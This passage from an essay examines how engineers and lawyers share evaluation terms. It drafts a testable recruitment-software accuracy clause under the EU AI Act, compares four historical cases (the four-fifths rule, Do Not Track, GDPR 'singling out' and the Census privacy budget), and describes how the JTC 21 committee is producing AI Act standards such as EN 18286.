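> The model shall achieve a macro-F1 of at least 0.90 on the held-out split, averaged over five seeds.

Another engineer could run this test as written. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, "macro" means averaging that score over the categories, the held-out split is data not used for training, and the seeds control the randomness in a run. But a lawyer can't tell from the test whose applications are in the split, whether the duty continues after an update, or who must prove a breach. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, so whoever chose it treated wasting a recruiter's time as just as serious as wrongly rejecting an applicant, probably without noticing.

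*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) attempts something similar for the whole Act. It derives technical requirements from the text, including Article 15, and connects them to existing benchmarks for language models. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they can't determine what level is "appropriate" for a particular use.

A drafter working alone might write this:

> The provider shall ensure a level of accuracy appropriate to the intended purpose and shall not unjustifiably disadvantage any applicant.

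A lawyer can tell who owes the duty, and the clause covers situations nobody foresaw. But it gives an engineer no more to measure than Article 15 does.

### A clause both groups can apply

With all the decisions in the table made, the clause might look like this. The numbers are as invented as the software.

> (1) This clause covers software that recommends applicants for office job interviews. The provider must state which jobs, countries and languages it tested. (2) An applicant is suitable if two recruiters, working separately and without seeing the software's recommendation, both find that the applicant meets the advertised requirements. (3) The provider must measure the share of suitable applicants whom the software recommends, using applications from the past twelve months that were not used to train it. (4) The provider must report this share, with its 95% Wilson interval, for all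 suitable applicants and separately for women, men, those under 55 and those aged 55 or over. (5) The lower end of each interval must be at least 90%. (6) The provider must repeat the measurement on copies of the same applications in a different file format and layout. No share may fall by more than two percentage points. (7) The provider must repeat both tests with new applications every twelve months, and before releasing any version that changes the recommendations. (8) If the software cannot read an application, or the application falls outside point 1, the software must pass it to a recruiter without a recommendation. The provider must report how many applications the software passed on.

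An engineer can build the tests from points 2 to 7, and a lawyer can identify the duty, who owes it, the evidence and the breach. The software in the example would fail despite its 95% accuracy. It recommended 90 of 100 suitable applicants, which gives a confidence interval from about 83% to 94%, and it would have needed to recommend 96 to pass.

The main value choices are visible and easy to change. A committee that thinks 90% is too lenient can edit point 5 without changing the rest, and a trade union that wants results for disabled applicants knows to ask for a change to point 4. Choosing recall in point 3 is also a value choice, because it protects suitable applicants but leaves employers with some unsuitable ones.

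The clause still has weaknesses. The count leaves out applicants on whom the two recruiters disagree, who are likely to include people with unusual careers, so the provider should report how many there were. Point 6 tests only two kinds of change. The software may also pass every test and still reject a suitable 57-year-old, who would then have to rely on other law, such as the law against discrimination.

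### When the number goes out of date

The 90% in point 5 may be sensible when the committee writes it and too low a few years later. Under the Act's preamble, which AESIA (2025) quotes in its accuracy guide, systems should meet an appropriate level of accuracy in light of their purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The appropriate level should therefore rise as systems improve, but a number in a published standard stays the same until a committee revises it. Until then, the presumption of conformity would protect a provider whose software was well behind its competitors'. Nolte and colleagues warn that standards can go out of date, and Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks risk becoming obsolete within months.

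The standard could instead prescribe a process. It would leave out the 90% figure and require the provider to choose a threshold before testing, compare it with what similar systems and human recruiters achieve, explain in writing why it is high enough, and repeat these steps at set times. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist along these lines, with questions about which thresholds indicate an appropriate level and whether the provider can update its metrics if the EU issues new benchmarks. The Act already requires many parts of such a process, including regular review of risks, an explanation of the metrics, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

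Process requirements suit the variety of high-risk systems better than any single number, and they leave a record that a court can examine. The JRC researchers want standards of this kind for both accuracy and robustness. The robustness standards would include criteria for choosing measures and conditions for testing them. The researchers also warn that too many abstract requirements would be counterproductive.

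Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one general text can do this. They call standards that are both generic and sensitive to context "a hardly feasible ambition", and point out that the Commission formally requested something more concrete, namely verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options. They propose general standards with more detailed ones for each field, plus a repository of methods and benchmarks that the standards bodies maintain and providers can add to. This would keep the methods current, but providers' contributions would only be informative, and providers have an interest in suggesting tests that their own products pass.

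The more serious objection is that a provider can follow a process carefully and still sell bad software. It could choose a threshold of 70%, write ten pages justifying that choice and retest every year. An engineer could confirm that the tests took place, and a lawyer could confirm that the justification existed, without anyone outside the company having decided that it was acceptable to reject three suitable people in ten.

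A committee can reduce this risk by keeping a minimum standard alongside the process. The minimum could be relative. For example, the software might have to recommend at least as many suitable applicants as recruiters working at their normal speed on the same applications. The minimum would then rise or fall with the recruiters' performance. But if those recruiters regularly overlook older applicants, software that overlooks them just as often would pass, so the recruitment clause also needs a fixed minimum for each group, with a date by which the committee must reconsider it.

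## How earlier shared terms failed or held: hiring, web tracking and privacy

A fixed minimum for each group is an old idea in American hiring law. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for how far one group's hiring rate can fall below another's before the agencies take notice. Computer scientists later made this rule a definition of fairness and built it into software. Engineers and lawyers have also shared three terms in privacy law: a browser signal, a phrase from an EU regulation, and a number that determines how much the US Census Bureau blurs its statistics. Enough time has passed to see how all four worked out.

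### The four-fifths rule in hiring

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer can break this law without intending to discriminate, by using a test that looks neutral but screens out far more of one group than another and isn't related to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact.

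As a quick first check under the Guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 21 of 100 female ones, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the agencies may ask questions. A court requires much more, starting with proof from the plaintiff that a particular practice caused the gap. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff must show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have reduced the gap.

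A ratio is a poor guide by itself because it leaves out how many people applied. Suppose a small firm hires 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, so the firm fails the four-fifths rule. But if the firm had chosen ten applicants at random, it would have seen a gap at least this large in either direction about two times in three, since the only smaller gap comes from hiring five men and five women.

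Now suppose a large company hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.84, so the company passes, but the gap is eight percentage points. That is more than eleven times the standard error, the usual measure of how far chance moves such a figure. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, and at the men's rate the company would have hired 800 more women. The regulation has exceptions that let agencies disregard a large gap based on a handful of people, or act on a smaller one that is statistically and practically significant.

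Computer scientists took over the number without the exceptions. In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues defined a data set as having disparate impact if the minority's rate of good outcomes, divided by the majority's, is 0.8 or less. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced what had changed between the regulation and this definition:

- Under the regulation, a low ratio is something that agencies generally regard as evidence. Under the definition, a low ratio is disparate impact.
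- The regulation covers employment decisions, while the definition covers any decision with a good and a bad outcome, such as a loan.
- The regulation compares each sex, race or ethnic group with the most successful one. The definition allows only two groups and always compares the minority with the majority.

The last change can reverse the result. If an employer hires 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority, the regulation flags the majority's low rate. Anyone who applies the definition divides 60 by 40, gets 1.5 and sees no problem. The result also depends on which outcome the user counts. An employer who hires 90% of men and 80% of women has a hiring ratio of 0.89, which looks acceptable, but rejects women twice as often as men.

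The 80% threshold then spread through free software packages that engineers use to check their models for bias. Watkins and colleagues examined packages with at least 600,000 downloads in total, and most of these packages suggest the threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applies it to other measures, including the rate of false alarms. Audit-AI's documentation describes 0.80 as a legal requirement. Microsoft's Fairlearn, the most downloaded, suggests no threshold and does not use the legal term, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold there, found none, and borrowed 80% from IBM's package.

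Watkins and colleagues call this "epistemic trespassing", in which experts in one field pass judgment in another where they lack competence. That seems a little harsh on the computer scientists. The agencies wrote a rule that people could apply without a statistician or a lawyer, which made it easy to copy. It is out-talk in Galison's sense, and someone who meets it outside hiring law can't tell that it no longer applies. Download counts are also weak evidence of use. Some engineers may have treated the ratio as a sign that a result needed a closer look, much as the agencies did.

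The rule's legal standing is now shaky. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel accepted that the Guidelines were still in effect but concluded that they are unconstitutional. It argued that they allow liability for unequal effects whatever the employer intended, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. The office would still allow statistics as one piece of evidence of deliberate discrimination.

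The opinion also attacked the part of the Guidelines left out of the software, the rules for proving that a hiring test predicts performance on the job. One kind of study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements, including means and standard deviations for every selection procedure. The opinion agreed with a law professor who had called such requirements incomprehensible to the typical employer. So the simple part of the Guidelines spread too widely, and government lawyers found the technical part, which had not spread, unusable.

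The opinion changes less than its title might suggest. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which requested it, and that it is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the Commission plans to withdraw the Guidelines effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

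Workers and state authorities will still be able to bring disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. But employers will lose the Commission's guidance on how to defend a hiring test. The software packages will still include the 80% threshold until someone edits them.

### Do Not Track

The second term began as a plan for a shared technical standard, to be written by a committee that included the disputing parties. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the standards behind web pages, set up its Tracking Protection Working Group in 2011. Under the plan, people who didn't want companies to track them across the web could say so once, in their browser settings. The browser would then send a short signal with every request, for each website to read.

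The group had to write two texts, a format for the signal and an account of what a website must do when it receives one. The format, which was easier, reached the stage at which W3C invites developers to try out a specification, as the National Law Review's *Web Standards Group Releases Candidate Recommendation* reported. The other text was meant to define what the preference meant and which practices would comply with it. In a W3C draft for a February 2013 meeting, the editors had streamlined the wording. They noted that the group had not formally adopted it and that they would rewrite the introduction once the substance was closer to final.

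The members included consumer advocates, American and European regulators and a dozen large corporations, as well as the advertising bodies, according to a trade-body director quoted on the website of Consumer Watchdog, an American consumer group. Mike Zaneis, the lawyer for one of the advertising bodies, said his organization had to stay because if only two parties sat at the table, "those two stakeholders would write the standard".

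In July 2013 the advertisers proposed a compliance rule that would have let them keep targeting adverts by browsing habits, even for users who had turned on the Do Not Track signal. The chairs rejected the proposal because it conflicted with the group's charter and the prevailing opinion among its members, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Ad Industry Hints It Will Ignore W3C’s Do-Not-Track Recommendation*. That September the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry coalition, left the group.

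Each side had its own account of the failure. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3*, privacy campaigners blamed the large advertising companies for opposing any system that gave consumers control. In *It Is Time to Move On from the W3C “Do Not Track” Process*, the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body that had spent three years in the group, wrote that it had joined to turn the phrase into a meaningful global standard.

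ANA's *Web Standards Group Moves Forward With Do-Not-Track Effort*, an undated report by an advertisers' association, says the remaining members had tentatively agreed that the signal means a user doesn't want advertising networks to collect data about them. But they also expected networks to be able to comply and still collect some kinds of data, and they hadn't agreed which kinds, so the definition didn't commit anyone to much.

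In Carlile's scheme, the dispute between advertisers and privacy advocates was a conflict of interest, which better definitions can't resolve. The advertisers understood what the privacy advocates wanted, and both camps had lawyers and technical staff, so the dispute wasn't a misunderstanding between engineers and lawyers. Having two texts also hid the conflict for a while, because work on the format could go ahead while the meaning remained open.

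By the end, the group had narrowed its task to what it could do. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016) covers a simple machine-readable way to express a preference. It allows one or two in-person meetings a year and a tenth of one staff member's time. The group hoped that websites might use the signal to manage the consent that EU privacy law requires for cookies. The group closed on 17 January 2019 (W3C, *Tracking Protection Working Group*). In that day's notice, xueyuan (2019) of W3C told members that the group had drafted the specification and sought consensus on implementing it.

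W3C published the format as a Note, which does not have the standing of a standard. The Note's stated reason was that there had not been "sufficient deployment of these extensions (as defined) to justify further advancement", as quoted in *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand*, a blog post by the consent-software company Baycloud.

California has since given legal force to a similar signal called Global Privacy Control. Under the state's privacy rules, a business that sells personal data must treat the signal as a valid request to stop selling that user's data. The signal is hardly more sophisticated than Do Not Track, but a legislature and a regulator, rather than a committee that included the advertisers, decided how websites must respond to it.

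### "Singling out" in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data but not anonymous data, so a hospital that makes its records anonymous can share them freely. The meaning of "anonymous" therefore matters a great deal. The preamble mentions one test, which is to consider the means "reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out" to identify a person. The phrase "singling out" appears nowhere else in the regulation.

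The Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU privacy regulators, had already explained in general terms that singling someone out means narrowing a group down to that person, which doesn't require a name. In one data set of people's movements, knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to distinguish 95% of the people. In 2014 the Working Party assessed several techniques for making data anonymous. It concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, but it was less confident about differential privacy.

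Cohen and Nissim (2019; journal version 2020), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, wanted a definition precise enough to prove such verdicts right or wrong. Their first attempt follows the regulators' words closely. An attacker succeeds by using the published data to write a description that fits exactly one person in the original records, and a technique is safe if nobody can do this.

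No technique can pass. Take the records of 365 random people and suppose that the hospital publishes nothing at all. The attacker guesses "born on 15 March". Ignoring leap years, each person has a 1 in 365 chance of fitting, so the chance that exactly one of them does is

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37%.

The group's size hardly affects the attacker's chance of isolating someone, as long as the attacker picks a description that fits about one person in a group of that size. Even a hospital that released none of its records would therefore violate a rule against isolating anyone.

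Cohen and Nissim address this by comparing the attacker with someone who guesses blind, whose success rate is the baseline. The baseline is 37% for a vague description such as a birthday, but close to zero for a very specific one, such as a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March. An attacker who isolates someone with a description that specific 10% of the time must have learned something from the published data. In their terms, an attacker "predicate singles out" a person by isolating them with a yes-or-no description, or predicate, much more often than the baseline for a description that specific. A technique is secure if no attacker can do this with what it publishes.

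K-anonymity fails this test. To make a table k-anonymous, a publisher blurs details such as age and address until every row looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Suppose k is 5, and the table shows five women aged 50 to 54 in one postcode with the same rare illness. An attacker can't tell the five apart, but can add a condition that a fifth of people meet, such as a birthday between 1 January and 14 March. The probability that exactly one of the five women fits is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%. For larger groups, with a condition that one in k people meet, it falls towards 37%. Unlike the earlier birthday guess, this attack uses a description so specific that a blind guess would almost never isolate anyone. The more useful the publisher keeps the table, the more specific its descriptions and the stronger the attack.

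Cohen and Nissim proved that differential privacy prevents predicate singling out. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the chance of any given published result, which is usually achieved by adding random noise. Their conclusions about both techniques are therefore the opposite of those in the regulators' guidance.

They also proved that two releases can each be secure alone but reveal a person's record together, which is a problem for anyone who approves publications one at a time. In their example, one release contains the record in encrypted form and the other contains the key.

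A lawyer might reply that the attacker with the birthday trick has not identified anybody. The attacker doesn't know which woman fits, or whether exactly one does, and the GDPR is concerned with means that people are reasonably likely to use. Cohen and Nissim partly answer this objection. They offer their test as a necessary condition for anonymity, not a full definition, and they assume a weak attacker who knows nothing beyond the published data. A technique that claims to protect against everybody should at least withstand this attacker. Their argument is persuasive against claims that a technique always makes data anonymous, but it doesn't establish that a court would regard a 41% chance of isolating an unknown woman as singling her out.

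Regulators have not taken up the definition, so the exchange so far resembles a silent trade in which only one side has taken part. The European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party in 2018. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, it still told national authorities to use the 2014 guidance, under which data count as anonymous if nobody can single people out, link records or infer information. The baseline has fared better among researchers. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) builds on the earlier proof to argue that a regulation should not demand the impossible. A rule against all isolation would do so, since even a technique that releases nothing would break it. But the paper continues its writers' own earlier work, so it hardly counts as an outside endorsement.

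### The Census Bureau's privacy budget

The U.S. Census Bureau did adopt differential privacy. Title 13, a federal law, requires the bureau to keep individual answers confidential. For decades it did this by suppressing some tables and swapping some households' records between places, and it kept the details of the swapping secret. Then it attacked its own published figures from the 2010 census. By combining them with public data, it reconstructed the records of as much as 17% of the population, according to *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020).

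In 2017 the Census Bureau announced that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. It had used the method since 2008 for a smaller product, a map of where people live and work, but *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (2018) reports that this did little to prepare it. Nobody had a ready-made way to apply differential privacy to a national census, so the Bureau had to develop one.

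The term that its engineers shared with everyone else was the privacy-loss budget, written ε (epsilon). For any possible publication, the budget sets how far one person's presence in the data can affect its probability:

Pr(publication with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(the same publication without it).

With ε at 0.1, the probability can change by a factor of about 1.1, and with ε at 1 by about 2.7. A common way to publish a count is to add random noise that averages 1/ε in size, so at ε = 0.1 the published count is off by about ten people on average. That error is negligible in a city of 500,000, but in a census block with 20 residents it is half the population. Each further table uses up more of the budget, which is a good name because the amounts add up. Because they add up, differential privacy also avoids the problem of two releases that are safe separately but unsafe together.

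Engineers treat ε as a setting with a known effect on accuracy, but lawyers find no such setting in Title 13, because a publication either reveals what someone told the Bureau or it doesn't. Local officials who used the figures to plan schools or draw voting districts saw errors that the Bureau had added on purpose. Still, all three groups could argue about whether ε should go up or down.

After users complained that test data were too inaccurate, the Census Bureau raised the total privacy-loss budget for the figures that states use to draw districts from 12.2 in its April 2021 test files to 19.61 in June. Taken literally, 19.61 allows one person's data to change the probability of a published result by a factor of about 330 million. That is a worst case added up over every table, and the real loss is probably far smaller, but nobody could work out from Title 13 why 19.61 is lawful and 30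 would not be. A committee inside the Bureau chose the number, which is a value judgment expressed as a measurement, like the 90% in a clause on recruitment software.

The Bureau was far more open about the new method than about swapping. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) recounts that the Bureau published the source code of an early version, more than 62,000 lines, and in October 2019 reissued the 2010 figures as the new system would have produced them, so that users could compare the two sets. The Bureau also published measures of data quality as the design changed.

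A demographer can use reissued figures, but 62,000 lines of code are of little help to a county planner. Even specialists struggled with the file of noisy counts that the Bureau released. The Bureau had produced these counts before adjusting them into consistent tables, and researchers need them to calculate the error. McCartan, Simko and Imai (2023), in *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users*, found the file so hard to access and work with that they published instructions for making it usable.

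Abdu and Jacobs studied this case with Lauren Chambers and Deirdre Mulligan in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (2024), using public documents and Star and Griesemer's idea of boundary objects. They concluded that such objects cannot connect distant communities unless trusted experts accompany the objects and help people adopt them. They also found that participation has to extend to policy choices, because a debate confined to technical design can hide the values involved.

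This fits what happened at Berkeley, where Grinnell's forms worked among people he also instructed, and it resembles the role of the ambassadors in gravitational-wave physics. The conclusion rests on one case, and documents may not show how much informal explaining went on. But it does explain why people still distrusted the result when the Bureau had been so open with information.

The privacy-loss budget did hold in one practical sense, since the Census Bureau published the 2020 redistricting figures under it in August 2021 and states drew their maps from those figures.

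### The four cases on the six conditions

The six conditions for a trading zone give a rough way to compare the cases. The entries are judgments, and someone who knew the people involved might change a few.

| Condition | Four-fifths rule | Do Not Track | Singling out | Census budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable practices on each side | Yes | Yes, but the main split was over business interests | Yes | Yes |
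| The same object | No. One name covers a body of law and a ratio | The signal, yes. "Tracking", no | Partly. Both mean isolating a person, but only one side has a baseline | Yes, one published number |
| Shared rules for handling it | No. The exceptions and defences got lost | For sending it, but not for obeying it | No. The two sides reach opposite results on k-anonymity | Inside the Bureau, yes. Many users could not follow them |
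| Regular contact | Little sign of any | Yes, for years | Little sign of any | Yes, though uneven |
| A reason to continue | Each side could carry on alone | Advertisers could leave at little cost | Regulators lost nothing by not replying | Yes. The Bureau had a legal duty and a census to publish |
| Both sides contribute | Lawyers supplied a number, and engineers changed its meaning | Yes, until the advertisers left | Law supplied the phrase and mathematicians the definition | Yes. Complaints from users changed the number |

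The Do Not Track group had the most contact and still failed, which supports the doubt about how much daily contact matters. The census differs most clearly in that neither side could walk away, since the Bureau had to publish and states had to draw districts from something. The table also suggests that someone must be responsible for revising a shared number. The Bureau could change its privacy budget when users objected, but nobody had the job of correcting the 0.8 threshold once it was in other people's software.

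Four cases can't prove any of this, particularly since it is easy to find a missing condition in a case already known to have gone wrong. A bigger reason for doubt is that a harmonised standard for AI is jointly drafted and has legal backing, and none of the four cases had both. In the hiring and singling-out cases, engineers picked up a legal term after the lawyers had finished writing, so the two groups never had to agree on a text. The Census Bureau made its decision and then consulted. The Do Not Track group wrote a text jointly, but it had no law behind it.

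A harmonised standard would come from a joint committee and would also shift the burden of proof. Advertisers could leave the Do Not Track group and carry on as before, but a company that leaves a European standards committee may find that its competitors have written the easiest route to compliance. It therefore has more reason to stay, and to weaken the text while it is there.

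## Judging the European standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee for AI standards, in June 2021. Unlike the Do Not Track group, it has a law behind it. By early December 2026 one of its standards, EN 18286, had taken effect under the AI Act. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, and sets no level of performance for any AI system. Providers still have no harmonised standard to rely on for accuracy and robustness.

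### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

JTC 21 writes standards at the Commission's request. The Commission sent its first request, M/593, in 2023, before legislators had adopted the Act. In 2025 it replaced this with M/613, which covers the duties for high-risk systems and the provider's quality management. National standards bodies appoint the experts who write the texts in working groups. Bodies from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, vote on each finished standard and must then adopt it as a national standard without changes.

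The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Engineers and drafters meet regularly at only one step.

| Step | Who acts | Contact between engineers and drafters |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission officials write it, and CEN and CENELEC accept or refuse | Officials send a document |
| Drafting | Experts in working groups | They meet. Officials explain the Act and comment, but do not write |
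| Interim review | About a dozen officials, in February 2025 | Officials send comments on every draft |
| Public enquiry | Anyone interested, through a national standards body | Commenters send documents |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | They accept or reject a finished text |
| Legal check | Commission officials with a checklist | The committee sends its text and waits |
| Citation | The Commission | It publishes a reference in the Official Journal |

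Seven officials have observer status in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. They attend plenary sessions, working groups and smaller task groups. The Commission says this lets them spot problems that would otherwise lead it to reject a finished standard, as often happened when it relied on outside consultants. Engineers still draft and lawyers still check, but the lawyers check throughout the drafting, so they can raise objections before the standard is finished.

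However, the officials can only persuade. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows EU law and matches the Act's requirements. Separating legal from technical questions makes sense for a standard on bolt threads, but in an AI evaluation a technical choice may also be a legal decision. One example is the rule for what happens when a confidence interval straddles the threshold.

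The checklist for the final review makes this harder. Engineers would welcome much of it, since it calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. But it also requires the committee to avoid interpreting legal requirements. Defining a "suitable applicant" is an interpretation of the law, so the checklist gives the committee a reason to present such decisions as purely technical.

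Another criterion is that requirements should apply to the product, not to a company's competence or resources. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, partly reproduced on CEN's catalogue page *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has a clause on competence and another on resources. The Commission cited the finished standard anyway, presumably because the Act requires a quality management system, which has to concern the company.

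### One cited standard

The committee missed the first request's deadline of April 2025. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, what each standard covered and how the standards fitted together. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could be published after a successful public enquiry, without the separate formal vote. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was still concerned about the delay.

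EN 18286 went to enquiry in October 2025. CEN's catalogue lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard apparently did not need the shortcut. It was adopted on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October.

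Two other drafts are in progress. The risk management draft, prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), went to enquiry in May 2026. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for comment in October.

EN 18286 took a year to get from enquiry to citation. At that pace, the risk standard would be cited around May 2027 and the bias standard around October 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first high-risk duties to December 2027, and the rest apply from August 2028. A provider of recruitment software might therefore have two months to test its data against the final bias standard. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but a difficult enquiry could cause delays.

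On 7 October 2026 the Commission also proposed a law to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs how European standards are made. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe. EU laws usually take more than a year to pass, so this one will probably come too late for the first AI standards.

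The Do Not Track group finished the format of its signal long before it could agree on what the signal meant, and JTC 21 has also finished first the text that depends least on agreement about tests. Under the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a provider chooses how to meet each requirement of the Act, including accuracy. It can use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, some other standard or a technical solution of its own. The draft gives the example of a maker of fall detectors that uses a solution it developed internally. There is no cited harmonised standard for accuracy yet. Until there is, a provider can follow EN 18286 faithfully with an accuracy test that nobody outside the company has approved.

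### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. In its answer, the Commission relies on a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group sent out in March 2025. The results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts.

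Both claims could be true. A head count counts a company's full-time standards specialist the same as an academic who comes to one meeting in four. "Independents" could include consultants whose clients sell AI systems, and the Observatory had asked for a rule that consultants disclose their clients. The Commission cannot settle this because it holds no statistics of its own. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

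Neither side says how many members are engineers and how many are lawyers. The Commission says the questionnaire covers such things as nationality, gender and the interests members represent. A committee could be balanced between companies and campaigners and still have hardly anyone who knows how a court would read a clause, or it could have plenty of lawyers, all from companies.

The Commission defends a large role for industry because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. The Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replies that this rule would shut out every company that provides AI systems. That seems right, and it is a good reason to include the companies' engineers, but it doesn't settle how many should take part or what they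 should disclose.

Four organisations have a recognised role in European standardisation on behalf of groups that would otherwise struggle to take part:

- Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for quality management and risk management.
- ETUC, the European trade union confederation, leads the inclusiveness task group.
- ANEC, for consumers, has experts in all the working groups. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.
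- ECOS, for the environment, mostly just follows the work.

According to European Commission figures, the EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year towards its running costs, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. These sums cover work on all European standards, not only those for AI. The Commission accepts that these organisations still find it hard to contribute because the work takes so long and costs so much.

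### What outsiders can see

Outsiders will have trouble finding out how a clause came about. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the participating bodies, and their code of conduct stops members from revealing who else was in a discussion. The committee offers ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which has about 500 subscribers, as evidence of its openness, but the newsletter refers readers with detailed questions to their national standards body. The public can see a draft when it goes to enquiry. Some national bodies make this easy, and the Greek one put CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) online.

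The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, but argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

A better argument for privacy is that people concede points more readily when nobody will quote them. That would matter in a trading zone, where members have to try out wording that their colleagues at home might dislike. But this argument would justify keeping names out of the minutes, and hardly withholding the documents altogether. Secrecy also makes the process harder to judge. Galison could say who sat next to whom in Room 4-133 and what one of them complained about, but no historian can yet do the same for JTC 21.

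Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting to explore whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use whatever means it has to make the bodies' procedures more open, and made a series of suggestions.

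Two days later the European Ombudsman's office published the news as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a title that makes the decision sound like more of a defeat for the Commission than it was. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, which in February had already called the standards bodies' rules of procedure internal matters for private organisations.

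### Where the word "performance" comes from

The texts of the standards are better evidence of who shapes them than the membership figures are. The enquiry draft of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), gives the source of most of its definitions. "Performance" is a good one to trace because every evaluation is supposed to measure it. The draft defines it as the "ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose" and adds two notes.

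The definition of performance comes from Article 3 of the Act, and the committee's only change was to remove the word "the". According to the first note, performance can relate to quantitative or qualitative findings. The same sentence appears in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, attached to a definition from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. The second note, which gives no source, makes the point a machine-learning engineer would make, that performance depends on the conditions of use. The wording then becomes muddled, adding that those conditions "can result in significant performance outcomes and which can be explicitly stated".

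The committee probably meant that results vary with the conditions and that providers can state those conditions. In standards, "shall" marks a duty and "can" only a possibility, so this definition makes stating the conditions optional, even though an engineer's first question about any score is how somebody got it. Any duty to report the conditions would have to come from the draft's clauses on test plans and test reports.

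Engineers usually use "performance" to mean a score on a chosen metric. For the invented recruitment software, that would be the 95% of applications it got right. The Act defines performance as the ability to do the job the provider sells the software for, and the 95% is only evidence of that ability. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines the word twice, once as a "measurable result", from ISO 9000, and once as the Act does. A reader who misses the distinction could take a good score as proof that the software can do its job.

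Galison found that at the Rad Lab the physicists supplied the terms and the engineers supplied the rules for combining them. For the definition of "performance", legislators supplied the words and a third profession, standards writers, supplied the rules. The standards writers removed the opening "the" because a definition must be able to replace the term it defines in any sentence. Elsewhere they changed the Act's "may" to "can" for a similar reason.

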